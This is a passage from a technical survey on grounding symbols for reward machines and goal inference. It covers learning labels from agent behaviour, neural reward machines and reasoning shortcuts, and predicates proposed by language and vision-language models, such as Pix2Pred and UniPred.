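The solver's answer to the patrol task is a table that gives each of the 16 cells a label from 1 to 4. A person looking at the map can call label 2 "room B", but the solver has found only that the cells with label 2 affect the agent's memory in the same way. The pickup cell in the warehouse might matter because it contains a shelf, because it is warm or because its floor is blue. If these features always occur together, the agent behaves the same way whichever one matters.

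Swapping the names of labels is harmless here because the names have no meaning yet. It can be an error when a task is specified in advance and its symbols have fixed meanings, as in "Symbols learned from reward when the task is known".

The table also has no labels for cells beyond the original 16. If someone moved the shelf or built a new room, the observer would have to collect new histories and solve the problem again. A shelf detector could label the new map immediately, if shelves were what mattered. The researchers suggest learning labels from images instead, possibly with pretrained models, but someone would then have to choose which features to use, as Baert and colleagues did.

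The method also misses distinctions that don't affect memory. Suppose a robot always avoids wet cells and, in any given cell, acts the same whatever it has done before. Then there are no negative examples and no reason to give wet and dry cells different labels, so the solver would return a machine with one state. A later step, which looks for rewards that make the observed behavior optimal, could reveal the problem, because rewards that treat wet and dry cells alike would not explain the robot's detours.

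Conversely, a distinction can affect an agent's memory without being part of its goal. In the cookie test from "Observations, propositions and goal hypotheses", the agent has to remember which room it has searched because it can't see the other rooms. An observer who sees the whole map could record the agent taking different actions in the same state, depending on its earlier searches, and the solver would treat the search history as progress through a task. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* identifies limited observation as a second source of memory and leaves it for future work.

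This problem is especially relevant to trained agents because the machine and labels can be found even when the agent's behavior is not optimal. Shehab and colleagues point out that their earlier method uses optimality only to find rewards. This is an advantage over Chou and colleagues' method, which can treat a pointless detour as a requirement. But if an agent has a pointless habit that depends on its history, the solver will still encode it in the machine.

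### Estimating the policy from recordings

So far, the observer has known the exact probability of each action after each history. An observer with only recordings has to estimate these probabilities, and two estimates will almost always differ slightly even if the true probabilities are the same. Treating every difference as a negative example would give the solver false constraints.

Shehab and colleagues therefore accept a pair only if the difference is large enough for the amount of data. Let $d$ be the sum of the absolute differences between the two estimated sets of action probabilities, and let $n$ be the number of times the agent was in the same cell after one of the histories. The chance that this history's estimate is off by more than $d/2$ is at most

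$$(2^{|\mathcal{A}|} - 2)\, e^{-n d^2 / 8}$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. The method adds this bound for the two histories and accepts the pair if the total is below a chosen limit. With four actions, a limit of 0.05 and a large difference of $d = 1$, the agent must visit the cell at least 51 times after each history. If $d$ is only 0.2, it takes 1,266 visits.

Known labels make this easier because the observer can pool all the paths that produce the same trace. Without labels, the observer doesn't yet know which paths to pool, and needs separate visits to each exact sequence of cells. In the patrol task, 51 visits to each of the 382,000 histories would take more than ten million episodes, even if the agent took every path equally often.

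All the tests with estimated policies used known labels. In one task, the agent had to build three block arrangements in order. 24 solutions remained after 1,000 demonstrations, and four after 5,000. After a million, the two that remained were both the true machine, with its states named differently.

In a harder test, a simulated arm with two joints had to reach a blue, a yellow and a red target in that order. The researchers divided its continuous states into about 17.4 million discrete ones and recorded a million trajectories. At the loosest of three limits, they obtained 1,472 negative examples, about 28 of them (1.9%) false. The solver found no solution that satisfied all of these constraints. The researchers then used weighted MAX-SAT, a variant that keeps the rules for a well-formed machine but may violate some negative examples. It found two machines, each under two sets of names.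 The same two remained when the researchers used the true machine to remove the false examples.

They also applied the method to recordings of thirsty mice in a dark maze with 127 locations, using the labels "water", "home" and "everything else". With two machine states allowed, the method found a single machine, in which a mouse first seeks water and then explores or goes home. This agrees with earlier analyses of the mice, but the fitted rewards explained little of the detailed behavior. The distance between the resulting policy and the mice's estimated policy was 2.66, compared with 2.97 for random movement.

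### When no labeling fits

If the solver proves that no solution exists, at least one assumption is wrong. There may be too few labels or too few machine states, the non-stuttering rule may not apply, or some negative examples may be false, as with the robot arm.

An observer can rule out a shortage of labels by allowing as many labels as there are environment states. Every state can then have its own label, so more labels would add nothing. If a solution then appears, the original limit was too low for a machine of the allowed size. In the corridor, for example, two labels fail and three succeed. If there is still no solution, and the negative examples are correct, the machine needs more states or the non-stuttering rule must be dropped.

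Finding a solution is weaker evidence that the limits are right. If every environment state has its own label and the non-stuttering rule is off, a machine with a separate state for every recorded history can satisfy any finite set of negative examples just by memorizing those histories. A small machine that fits many histories is stronger evidence, especially if it also predicts behavior after longer histories.

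The two limits also interact. Suppose the corridor agent has to change cells at every step and the non-stuttering rule is off. Cells 1 and 2 can then share a label, because a machine with four states can locate the agent by counting steps after cell 3. This machine fits every history as well as the one with three labels and two states. Under the two-state hypothesis, the agent recognizes the left end of the corridor, while under the four-state hypothesis it counts its steps. Shehab and colleagues define the minimal machine as the one with the fewest states, which favors the two-state hypothesis, but a preference for fewer labels would favor the other.

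## Symbols learned from reward when the task is known

Swapping the names of labels did no harm in the patrol task, but it can be a serious error when the task is given in advance. An agent may have the instruction "visit the pickaxe, the lava and the door, in any order" without knowing what a pickaxe looks like. It must then learn the labeling function from observations and rewards. If it swaps the labels for pickaxes and lava, it can still earn full reward.

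### A reward machine with a trainable labeling function

Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024) developed a method for this problem in *Neural Reward Machines*. Their agent moves around a Minecraft-inspired grid that contains a pickaxe, a gem, a door and lava. There are five symbols, one for each item and one for an empty cell, and exactly one is true at each step.

The agent has the correct reward machine for its task but no labeling function. A neural network called the *grounder* fills the gap by giving each symbol a probability, and a softened version of the machine turns these probabilities into a predicted reward:

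$$p_t = g_\theta(s_t) \qquad\quad q_t = \sum_i p_t[i]\; q_{t-1} M_i \qquad\quad \hat r_t = q_t R$$

Here $g_\theta$ is the grounder with adjustable weights $\theta$, and $p_t[i]$ is the probability it gives to symbol $i$ in state $s_t$. The row vector $q_t$ holds a probability for each machine state. The matrix $M_i$ has a 1 wherever symbol $i$ moves the machine from the row's state to the column's state, and 0 elsewhere. The matrix $R$ links each machine state to its reward, so $\hat r_t$ gives a probability for each possible reward.

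The training error is $-\log$ of the probability that $\hat r_t$ assigned to the reward the agent received. The formulas use only sums and products, so the training program can calculate how each weight affects the error and adjust the weights to reduce it, while keeping the machine fixed.

The three-item task has eight machine states, one for each set of targets already visited. Suppose the reward shows how many targets the agent has visited, and the grounder gives the first cell these probabilities: pickaxe 0.4, lava 0.2, door 0.1, gem 0.2 and empty 0.1. The machine then predicts with probability 0.7 that the agent has visited one target. If the reward confirms this, the error is $-\log 0.7 \approx 0.36$. Training raises the combined probability of the three targets, but the reward doesn't show which one the cell contains.

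Suppose the grounder gives a cell equal probabilities of being the pickaxe and the lava, and the agent stays there for a second step. The formula treats the readings at the two steps as independent, like the belief tracker in "Event detectors that make mistakes", so it predicts with probability 0.5 that the agent has visited two targets. The reward shows that it has visited only one. Training can eliminate this error by making the grounder confident in a single symbol for the cell, even if that symbol is wrong.

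### Why a reward at the end teaches too little

If the agent earns a reward only after visiting all three targets, every reward in a failed episode is zero. A grounder that labels every cell "empty" predicts those rewards perfectly. A successful episode shows that the last cell was a target, but not which target it was or where the agent found the other two.

Umili and colleagues therefore use *reward shaping*, which makes the reward depend on how close the machine is to success. The eight machine states then share four rewards, one for each number of visited targets from zero to three. This gives the grounder feedback throughout an episode, although the reward for visiting a first target is the same whichever target it is.

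### Close to the true labels

The researchers tested the method in two versions of the grid. In one, the agent observes its coordinates. In the other, it sees a color image of the grid, 64 by 64 pixels in size. Four of the eight tasks require visits to two or three items, sometimes in a set order. The other four also have items to avoid. The researchers compared three kinds of agent, running each five times per task with different random seeds:

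| Agent | Information available | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | rewards | generally much worse, often stuck with a poor strategy |
| Neural reward machine | rewards and the task | close to the agent with true labels, especially with coordinates |
| Ordinary reward machine | rewards, the task and true labels | best |

Knowing the task was therefore a large advantage even without the labels. But the paper reports only rewards, not how often the grounder named a cell correctly. High rewards don't show that the names were correct, because an agent that confuses the pickaxe with the lava still keeps a correct count of the targets it has visited.

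### Counting reasoning shortcuts

Such a confusion is a *reasoning shortcut*, a wrong grounding that still gives the right outputs. To count shortcuts, let a mapping $\alpha$ give the learned symbol for each true symbol. Each of the five symbols could map to any of the five, so there are $5^5 = 3{,}125$ mappings. A mapping is consistent with the rewards if applying it to every possible trace leaves every reward unchanged.

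For "visit the pickaxe, the lava and the door, in any order", the survivors follow from two restrictions:

- Each target must map to a target, or the machine would miss a visit. The three must also map to different targets, or a visit to a second target would look like a return to the first. This leaves $3 \times 2 \times 1 = 6$ possibilities.
- The gem and the empty cell must not map to targets, so each can map to "gem" or "empty". This leaves $2 \times 2 = 4$ possibilities.

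Together they allow $6 \times 4 = 24$ mappings, which are the correct one and 23 shortcuts. Similar reasoning reproduces the counts that Umili and colleagues report for all eight tasks:

| Task | Surviving mappings | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| a and b in any order | 54 | $2 \times 3^3$ |
| a, b and c in any order | 24 | $6 \times 2^2$ |
| a, then b | 27 | $3^3$ |
| a, then b; c at any time | 4 | $2^2$ |
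| a and b in any order, avoiding c | 8 | $2 \times 2^2$ |
| a and b in any order, avoiding c and d | 8 | $2 \times 2^2$ |
| a, then b, avoiding c | 4 | $2^2$ |
| a, then b, avoiding c and d | 4 | $2^2$ |

The average is 27.3 for the tasks with nothing to avoid and 6 for the others. Umili and colleagues call these numbers relatively low, since 3,125 mappings are possible. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an introduction to reasoning shortcuts, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) call the number of shortcuts in the same study extremely high. They add that these shortcuts only rename symbols, but half of the 24 mappings above also merge the gem and the empty cell into one symbol.

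The number of surviving mappings matters less than which symbols they get wrong. In OfficeWorld's Coffee task, the required order rules out swapping coffee and office. The other seven labels can map to one another in $7^7 = 823{,}543$ ways, but all of them get coffee and office right. The three-item task has only 24 surviving mappings, and 20 of them get at least two targets wrong.

These counts also assume that the grounder labels all cells of the same kind alike. If it could instead label each cell separately, ten cells without a target would give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possibilities instead of 4, because each could be labeled "gem" or "empty".

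### Searching for the shortcuts

Traces can be arbitrarily long, so nobody can check a mapping on all of them one by one. Umili and colleagues' search algorithm starts with every mapping and all traces of length one. It discards any mapping that changes a reward, extends the traces by one symbol and checks again. In the three-item task, checking traces of length one reduces the 3,125 mappings to 108, and checking traces of length two leaves the final 24.

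Two rules allow the search to stop. The algorithm doesn't extend a trace if the original and its mapped version have both reached states that the machine can never leave, and it skips any added symbol that would change neither state. On average, the algorithm took 0.6 seconds for the tasks with nothing to avoid and 0.2 seconds for the others, while a brute-force check took about 435 and 400 seconds. Larger vocabularies remain a problem because the number of starting mappings grows very quickly, and nine labels already give $9^9$, or about 387 million.

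In the three-item task, the same 24 mappings would remain with or without reward shaping if the agent could try every possible trace. But with a reward only at the end, traces of length one or two would eliminate no mappings, since their rewards would all be zero. Shaping makes the useful evidence easier to find, but it can't identify which target is the pickaxe.

### Causes of shortcuts

Marconato and colleagues discuss a driving system that learns from dashcam images, with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". The system can mistake pedestrians for red lights and still stop every time it should. If someone then reuses it in an ambulance, with a new rule that allows it to pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance could drive into pedestrians even though the rule is correct.

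They trace shortcuts to four conditions:

- The rules give the same output for different combinations of symbols.
- The training data omit combinations that would expose the mistake.
- The training objective checks only the outputs.
- The network is flexible enough to learn the wrong mapping.

More varied data can sometimes resolve the ambiguity. Suppose a system sees images of two digits and learns only from their sum. If its only examples are 4 and 5, with the sum 9, and 3 and 2, with the sum 5, it could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Adding a pair of fives with the sum 10 would let it identify 5, and therefore 4. Adding a 5 and a 3 with the sum 8 would let it identify the other two digits. Extra data can't resolve the ambiguity in the three-item task, because all 24 mappings are consistent with every possible trace.

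### Several tasks or a few labels

Adding tasks can help if they use the same symbols. If the agent in the grid also has to learn "visit the pickaxe, then the lava", the order determines what those two symbols mean. The door is then the only target left, so four mappings remain. A third task, "visit the gem", distinguishes the gem from the empty cell and leaves only the correct mapping.

The choice of tasks matters. Marconato and colleagues show that adding a second task, saying whether the first digit is larger, doesn't remove all the shortcuts from the example with two sums. They recommend adding multiplication instead and say that only the correct mapping then remains. But sums and products don't depend on the order of the digits, so a system could still swap 4 with 5, and 2 with 3. Using all three tasks would rule this out.

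A person could also label some images directly. In the three-item task, labeling the pickaxe reduces the 24 mappings to 8, and then labeling the lava reduces them to 4. All three targets are then correct. Labeling the gem and an empty cell as well would leave one mapping. This works if the network treats other images of the same thing in the same way. A flexible network that reads several symbols from one image may instead learn the labeled combinations and make mistakes on others. Marconato and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, someone would have to label every combination. Having an AI model supply the labels is cheaper but can introduce errors.

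*Prototypes* can reduce the labeling needed. A person labels a few examples of each symbol, and the system classifies new images by their similarity to those examples. If each symbol's images form a separate cluster in the network's features, one labeled example per symbol can rule out as many shortcuts as full labeling.

Remedies without labels are less reliable. Training the system to reconstruct the image from its symbols discourages it from merging the gem with an empty cell, but it can still swap the pickaxe and the lava. Another remedy is to train several networks to find different groundings that all predict the outputs correctly. This doesn't remove the shortcuts, but a person can use disagreements between the networks to decide which symbols to label. Marconato and colleagues report that five to ten networks were enough in practice.

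### One grounder for 10,000 formulas

In *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026) trained one grounder and one agent on 10,000 tasks, each given as an LTL formula. The agent received a reward of 1 for satisfying a formula, −1 for irreversibly violating it, and 0 otherwise, with no reward shaping. The researchers moved the items in every episode because the grounder could memorize one image per symbol in a fixed grid.

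In a Minecraft-like grid, the grounder's accuracy leveled off within one million steps, about 5% of a full training run. The grounder learned faster and more consistently when the tasks included something to avoid, because failures then also provided feedback. In FlatWorld, where the agent moves smoothly among colored circles, accuracy exceeded 95%, but the grounder had more difficulty determining whether the agent was close enough to a circle to count as inside it.

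The researchers compared the agents with others that had the true labels, and with an earlier method that builds a network for each formula without producing explicit labels. The maximum average return is 1:

| Environment and tasks | Learned labels | True labels | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, sequences | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.951 |
| Grid, sequences with something to avoid | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.031 |
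| Grid, longer new sequences with something to avoid | 0.767 | 0.745 | −0.016 |
| FlatWorld, sequences | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.903 |
| FlatWorld, new tasks with more sequences | 0.930 | 0.983 | 0.138 |
| FlatWorld, sequences with something to avoid | −0.008 | 0.002 | −0.012 |

Every method failed on the tasks in the last row, including the one with true labels, although the grounder still exceeded 95% accuracy on them. An agent's performance can therefore be a poor guide to its grounding, since an agent can succeed with swapped symbols or fail with accurate ones.

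This is much stronger evidence of correct grounding than the 2024 results, because Pannacci and colleagues checked the learned labels against the true ones. But every symbol described where the agent was, and the grounder had the correct formula for each episode. Someone studying a finished agent can't usually retrain it on thousands of known tasks.

### Learning the task and the symbols together

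*Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) removes the assumption that the task is known. It makes the entries of $M_i$ and $R$ adjustable too, so the system learns the machine and the grounder from the same rewards. The method sharpens the probabilities that both produce to push them toward definite choices.

Dewidar and Umili used the same eight tasks, two kinds of observation and five seeds per task. The method generally earned more reward than recurrent networks, especially on tasks with something to avoid. Allowing 30 machine states instead of 5 made little difference. They gave the system the correct number of symbols, which they acknowledge is unrealistic in many settings. They too report only rewards, so the results don't show whether the method recovered the right symbols or machine.

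Swapped names are harmless here, as in "Labels recovered from an agent's behavior alone". But the symbols and the rules can also contain errors that cancel out, which Marconato and colleagues call *joint reasoning shortcuts*.

Suppose the task is to visit the pickaxe or the gem, and then the door. The grounder could use one symbol for both the pickaxe and the gem, and the machine could require that symbol before the door. Together they would predict every reward correctly, but the symbol would be useless for a new task that required the gem alone. Direct labels would separate the two items. But Marconato and colleagues note that a system can learn accurate symbols from labels and still learn the wrong rules.

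### A correct formula with the wrong meaning

The same ambiguity affects goal inference. Suppose an agent earns a reward for visiting the pickaxe and then the lava, and an observer tests the hypothesis "gem, then door" with a trainable grounder. The hypothesis can fit every reward if the grounder learns to label the pickaxe "gem" and the lava "door". All $5 \times 4 = 20$ formulas of this form with two different symbols can fit equally well. The rewards support the pattern "one thing, then another", but the observer needs labeled images or other evidence to decide what the two things are.

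A trainable grounder can also hide a missing proposition. In the earlier delivery task, the coffee must be in a clean cup, but no proposition mentions cups. With accurate, fixed detectors, contradictory outcomes would reveal the omission. If the images show the cup, a trainable grounder could instead learn to output "coffee" only when the cup is clean. The formula **F**(coffee ∧ **F** office) would then predict every reward, but a person reading it would not learn that the cup has to be clean. To find out, someone would have to test whether the grounder still outputs "coffee" when shown coffee in a dirty cup.

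## Predicates proposed by language and vision-language models

Dewidar and Umili's system learned its own symbols, but someone had to specify how many, and the symbols had no names. Pretrained models can supply named propositions. A *language model* such as GPT-4o has learned from text about keys, doors and cooking, so it can list events that probably matter in a task. A *vision-language model* also accepts images, so a researcher can ask it whether a proposition is true in a photograph.

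Some researchers have a language model write the labeling function as code that reads a simulator's variables. Others have a vision-language model propose predicates in words, then judge from images when each one holds.

### A labeling function in Python

Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-FM*, had GPT-4o write both the reward machine and the labeling function for tasks described in English. In one task, DoorKey, an agent in a grid has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a green square. The model receives an image of the grid, a list of its objects and possible actions, and a one-sentence mission that mentions the key, the door and the square. It first writes a reward machine whose events must be true-or-false conditions on the state. A second prompt asks for one Python function per event. For DoorKey, the model wrote four:

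| Event | What the code checks |
|---|---|
| `has_key` | the agent is carrying an object of type "key" |
| `not_has_key` | the agent is not carrying a key |
| `is_door_in_env_open` | there is an open door anywhere in the grid |
| `at_goal` | the agent's cell contains an object of type "goal" |

The machine gives the agent a reward of 0.2 for getting the key, 0.3 for opening the door and 1 for reaching the square. If the agent drops the key before opening the door, it loses 0.2. The model also writes an English instruction for each machine state. The agent receives this instruction in numerical form to indicate the next step.

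The prompt allows the code to read the contents of any cell, the agent's position and direction, the object the agent is carrying, the size of the grid, and properties of objects such as whether a door is locked. As in the bedroom games of Davidson and colleagues, these are the simulator's records, so correct code gives exact labels. In other tasks, the code also checks whether a key or door is yellow or red. But it cannot read pixels, so it could not define brightness in the green channel, which many of the maze agents in "Maze agents that follow a colour channel" seemed to rely on. An observer with only video of an agent could not run this code.

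### Catching mistakes in the code

A second model acts as a critic, using a checklist to check that every event has a function with a matching name, that each function is true exactly when the event holds, and that the machine covers unusual cases. It then either approves the work or lists changes for the first model to make. DoorKey took three rounds, and a person then confirmed that the result was correct.

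People intervened in three of the seven environments that Castanyer and colleagues list, and two of these interventions concerned missing events. In one task, the model had left out the event of the agent dropping the key, so a person asked for it. In another, the machine rewarded too few steps, and a person suggested crossing doors or entering new rooms as signs of progress. In the third environment, a set of robot tasks, a person changed only the sizes of the rewards.

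The published code and machines still have flaws. In one task, the function for entering the goal room only checks whether the agent is in the leftmost five columns, which would fail if the room were somewhere else. The machine for the robot tasks gives a reward of 0.2 for approaching an object and 0.4 for grasping it, but subtracts only 0.4 when the robot drops it. A robot that kept grasping and dropping the object would gain 0.2 each time, contrary to the paper's statement that none of its machines has such a loop.

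### Training with the generated machines

Most of the results are learning curves averaged over three runs. On three difficult grid tasks, agents with generated machines earned nearly the maximum reward. Ordinary agents, agents with a bonus for curiosity, and a language model that chose actions directly made no progress. Another method rewarded the agent when the current image resembled a description of the goal, according to CLIP, an older model that compares images with text. This method also failed, perhaps because the grids look unlike ordinary photographs.

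In a 3D world similar to Minecraft, the environment rewarded the agent only for mining a diamond. The generated reward machine added rewards for collecting wood, stone and iron first. Agents with the machine learned the whole sequence within ten million steps, while agents without it barely progressed. Nobody corrected the machine, and Castanyer and colleagues credit the model's knowledge of such games for this.

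The group also had several open models write machines and code for 1,000 further tasks. Larger models were more reliable, and Mistral-Small was better at writing machines than at writing labeling functions. Another language model graded the output, so these scores depend on its judgment.

The training results are good evidence that a language model can write useful labeling functions for familiar tasks, but weaker evidence that it can find the propositions behind an unknown goal. The environment's own reward still determined what counted as success. The model was also told the task, whereas an observer of a trained agent has no mission sentence to work from.

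### How "cooked" becomes a predicate

In *From Pixels to Predicates*, Athalye, Kumar and colleagues (2025) took the second approach. Their system, Pix2Pred, helps a robot plan with skills it already has, such as picking, placing and cooking. To plan, the robot needs *operators*, which specify what must be true before it uses a skill and what the skill changes. Pix2Pred learns the operators, and the predicates in them, from a few demonstrations. Each demonstration contains images taken before and after each skill, and the names of the skills and objects.

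In one simulated task, a robot picks up a raw patty, cooks it on a grill and puts it on a bun. The predicate "cooked" enters the robot's vocabulary in three steps:

1. *Proposal.* A vision-language model, GPT-4o in the simulations, lists statements that might matter, with synonyms and opposites. For the cooking step it suggests `raw(patty1)` beforehand and `cooked(patty1)` afterwards, as well as "grilled", "prepared" and "uncooked". The system removes statements about objects that don't exist, and turns the rest into general predicates such as `cooked(?p:patty)`, which apply to any patty.
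2. *Labeling.* The model judges every statement in every image as true, false or unknown, and the system treats "unknown" as false. After the first image, the model also sees the previous image, its previous answers and the name of the skill the robot just used. It has to describe what changed before it answers.
3. *Selection.* The system starts with no proposed predicates and repeatedly adds the one that most improves a planning score. The score is better when the learned operators reproduce the demonstrated plans and the planner has to search through fewer possibilities. The system stops when the improvement becomes too small.

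The predicate "cooked" improves the score because it explains why the robot uses the grill. The operator for making a burger then requires a cooked patty, which only the cooking skill can provide. Without the predicate, putting any patty on a bun would achieve the goal according to the operators, so the planner would skip the cooking.

Selection also favors predicates that the model labels consistently. The system groups uses of a skill by which predicates changed, so if the model sometimes leaves "raw" true when it should be false, one skill splits into several operators. To reduce the effect of such errors, the system accepts a precondition that holds in at least 80% of the relevant examples and discards operators that cover less than 5% of a skill's uses.

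However, "cooked" was already part of a goal predicate that the designers had supplied, `SomewhereAboveAndPrepped`, which is true when a patty is above a bun and cooked. Pix2Pred made "cooked" a separate predicate, which was useful for planning but didn't extend the range of goals.

The names of invented predicates can also mislead. In one version of the task, the system selected `empty_hands0`, which means that the robot is holding nothing. In another, it selected `clear5(?r:robot)`, which has the same meaning because it becomes false when the robot picks up an object and true again when the robot puts the object down. A person reading "clear" might think it means that nothing is on top of the robot.

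### Cleaning a table and making juice

Athalye and colleagues also tested Pix2Pred on a real robot, a Boston Dynamics Spot. They recorded people doing the tasks, six times for cleaning a table and ten times for making juice, and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to propose and judge predicates. The new tests changed the objects, the room or the goal. In one, the eraser was inside a bin, so the robot had to tip the bin out before wiping the table. The researchers counted a trial as successful if the system produced a correct plan:

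| Task | Pix2Pred | Vision-language model planning directly |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | 15 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Juice | 10 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

Both methods used the same demonstrations. In simulation, Pix2Pred did better than earlier approaches in four of the five settings. Letting the vision-language model choose the final predicates gave consistently worse results, because it also picked redundant ones such as "raw" and "available". Keeping all the proposed predicates, often more than 100, failed completely.

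All the failures on the real robot came from the vision-language model misjudging predicates during the tests. The model also had trouble telling whether a cup was under a particular valve of the juicer, no matter how the researchers named the predicate. They solved this by marking and labeling the two areas on the table. They also supplied the predicates "holding" and "hand is empty", because Spot's cameras can't see its hand.

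### Training a classifier from guessed effects

The system in *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models*, UniPred, still asks a language model for ideas but doesn't ask a model to judge images. For each proposed predicate, the language model guesses how each skill changes it. With $M$ skills, the guess is a list

$$\Delta \in \{-1, 0, 1\}^M$$

where −1 means that the skill makes the predicate false, 1 that it makes it true, and 0 that it leaves it alone. For "hand is empty", the correct entries are −1 for picking, 1 for placing and 0 for wiping. UniPred then trains a small neural network to give truth values that change in this way over the demonstrations. No one has to label an image.

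Suppose the language model wrongly predicts that placing has no effect on "hand is empty". In a demonstration where the robot picks up a toy, places it and picks up another, the network must output "false" after the first pick and after the placing. But the second pick is supposed to change "true" to "false", so the network must also output "true" just before it. The network can't output both values for the same state, so its error stays high. UniPred converts the error into a score from 0 to 100 and gives it to the language model, which revises its prediction.

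When the error falls below a limit, the predicate joins the pool, and a search similar to Pix2Pred's selects useful predicates from it. The search can also add quantifiers. In one task, for example, the robot may wipe the table only when no toys are on it. UniPred never succeeded at this task in simulation without quantifiers, but with them it succeeded in 93.4% of new tasks.

The researchers then compared methods on photographs of real scenes, using 20 demonstrations for each of two tasks. The following success rates are for planning in five new scenes per task:

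| Method | Table cleaning | Finding objects in clutter |
|---|---|---|
| UniPred | 92.0% | 98.0% |
| IVNTR, an earlier search without a language model, with quantifiers added | 90.0% | 96.0% |
| Pix2Pred with the right predicates and some correct labels | 73.3% | 87.3% |
| Pix2Pred with the right predicates | 33.3% | 18.0% |
| Vision-language model planning with handwritten rules | 11.3% | 30.0% |

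Without this help, Pix2Pred could not learn a usable model in either task, because it failed to propose predicates such as "hand is empty" and labeled cluttered scenes inconsistently. It did succeed at cleaning 15 times out of 15, but the designers had supplied "hand is empty" for that test. These results suggest that Pix2Pred depends heavily on which predicates it starts with.

On a real robot arm, UniPred scored 0.78 at table cleaning and 0.87 at finding objects, where 1 means succeeding on the first try every time. A person choosing the same skills scored 0.87 and 0.95.

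### How often a model sees that a predicate holds

Planning success measures the accuracy of labels only indirectly, because one wrong label can ruin a plan or make no difference. *Vision Language Models Cannot Plan, but Can They Formalize?* (He, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares the facts that models report with the true ones. A model receives images, an instruction and a fixed list of predicates, then writes down the objects, the facts that hold at the start, and the goal. A planning program then looks for a plan. The tests include 102 arrangements of real colored blocks, each photographed from four viewpoints, and 150 simulated household tasks.

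The revised study uses GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-235B, an open model. With one of five prompting methods, GPT-5.2 reported 80% of the true starting facts, and 89% of the facts it reported were correct. Qwen3-VL reported 75% of the true starting facts with one method and 6% with another. Stronger models have come out since, so current accuracy may be higher.

Both models were more likely to omit true facts than to report false ones. If a block was on the table with nothing on top of it, for example, a model might report only one of the two facts. These omissions matter for goal inference because a delivery goes undetected if the model misses the coffee, and "never break a decoration" can look true if it misses a breakage. If a model missed each event in the Coffee task 20% of the time, independently, it would detect both coffee and office in only 64% of deliveries where each occurred once. Pix2Pred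 adds to this bias by treating "unknown" as false.

The prompt also affects how accurate and complete a model's labels are. In one example, a prompt that asked for a description produced a correct account of a stack of three blocks but a wrong account of another stack. A prompt that asked about one predicate at a time produced a complete list of the blocks on the table but missed many facts about which blocks were clear or stacked. Athalye and colleagues expected asking about each statement separately to give more accurate labels but to take longer. When He and colleagues tried this, they found no advantage.

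Errors may also persist from one image to the next. When Pix2Pred labels a new image, it shows the model its previous answers. Athalye and colleagues found that the model sometimes relied on an earlier mistake, so during training they had it check its answers a second time. A tracker that treated every answer as independent evidence would become too confident, as the trackers in "Event detectors that make mistakes" did with repeated readings.

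Trained classifiers also make mistakes. UniPred's classifiers had trouble with unfamiliar objects and backgrounds until the researchers added altered copies of the training images. The classifiers then reached 97% accuracy for "in the box" and 88% for "hand is empty" on 100 new photographs per predicate.

### Can data correct a human vocabulary?

The main objection to these methods is that their proposals come from human language. An agent may use a feature that has no ordinary name, and a language model, like a person, is likely to propose "yellow" or "line" first. The usual reply is that the proposals are only a starting point and can be corrected or discarded using data.

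The UniPred experiments provide good evidence for this reply. In four simulated settings, the language model's first proposals, uncorrected, gave an average success rate of 25.0% on new tasks, compared with 94.2% for the full method. In another test, the researchers removed the names of the skills and known predicates from the prompt. Success barely changed, from 92.3% to 91.9%, but learning took about 18,600 seconds instead of 5,700. IVNTR, which uses no language model, reached 89.1% in about 21,100 seconds. In these tasks, then, human words mostly made the search faster and had little effect on what it could find.

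This works because the data determine what UniPred's classifiers detect, whatever the language model calls them. A classifier for "hand is empty" could detect an open gripper instead, if the gripper was open whenever the hand was empty in the data. This helps the search find predicates the language model didn't describe, but it also makes the names less reliable as descriptions of what the classifiers detect.

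Pix2Pred has less room for correction. It can discard any number of bad proposals, but Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that it fails if the initial pool lacks an important predicate. Some of that pool can come from sources other than language. In a simulated kitchen, the system selected "the surface's z value is above 1.59", a predicate that a program had generated by listing simple comparisons between recorded numbers and thresholds. It became true when the robot turned on a burner, probably because of a quirk in how the simulator stores burners, and few people would have suggested it.

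The same idea could help with the maze agents. A language model can easily write code that tests whether an object is bright in the green channel, if the code can read pixels and someone asks for such low-level features. The observer could then test seeking that feature as a possible goal, along with "seek yellow" and "seek a line". But the model would still have to choose from a huge number of possible pixel features, and if it left out the right one, selection could not restore it. UniPred also acknowledges that human knowledge constrains its predicates, through both the demonstrations and the pretrained models, and that finding less intuitive ones remains an open problem.

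### Useful for planning, irrelevant to the goal

These systems select predicates that help a robot reach a known goal, but an observer needs predicates that explain an unknown goal. People give both Pix2Pred and UniPred their goal predicates at the start, and Pix2Pred's test goals use only its initial predicates. The invented predicates describe the intermediate steps toward a goal.

Suppose a robot packs only green blocks. In Pix2Pred's demonstrations, each goal specifies particular objects, such as "the green block is in the cardboard box". The planner can reproduce every demonstration by packing those objects, without using the general predicate "is green", so the selection step would probably discard it. But "is green" would be the most important predicate for explaining the robot's goal.

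A score based on prediction would be more suitable. Liang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *ExoPredicator*, use one to learn how the world changes, including changes that continue without the robot, such as a jug filling under a tap. Their predicates are short Python programs that can put questions to a vision-language model. A language model proposes the programs, and the system looks for the set $\Psi$ that maximizes

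$$P(D \mid M_\Psi)\,P(M_\Psi)\,P(\Psi)$$

Here $D$ is the recorded experience, and $M_\Psi$ is the best model of the world's processes that the system can build from those predicates. The first factor rewards good predictions, and the other two favor simple models and fewer predicates. The system searches greedily, adding one predicate at a time, because there are too many possible sets to check.

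The robot also learns from failed plans. In one example, its first plan spilled water. It learned new predicates and processes from the failure, and its next plan succeeded. But the environment supplies the features of every tracked object, such as its 3D position, and the robot starts with basic predicates and a model of its own actions. Liang and colleagues tested the system only in five simulated tabletop environments.

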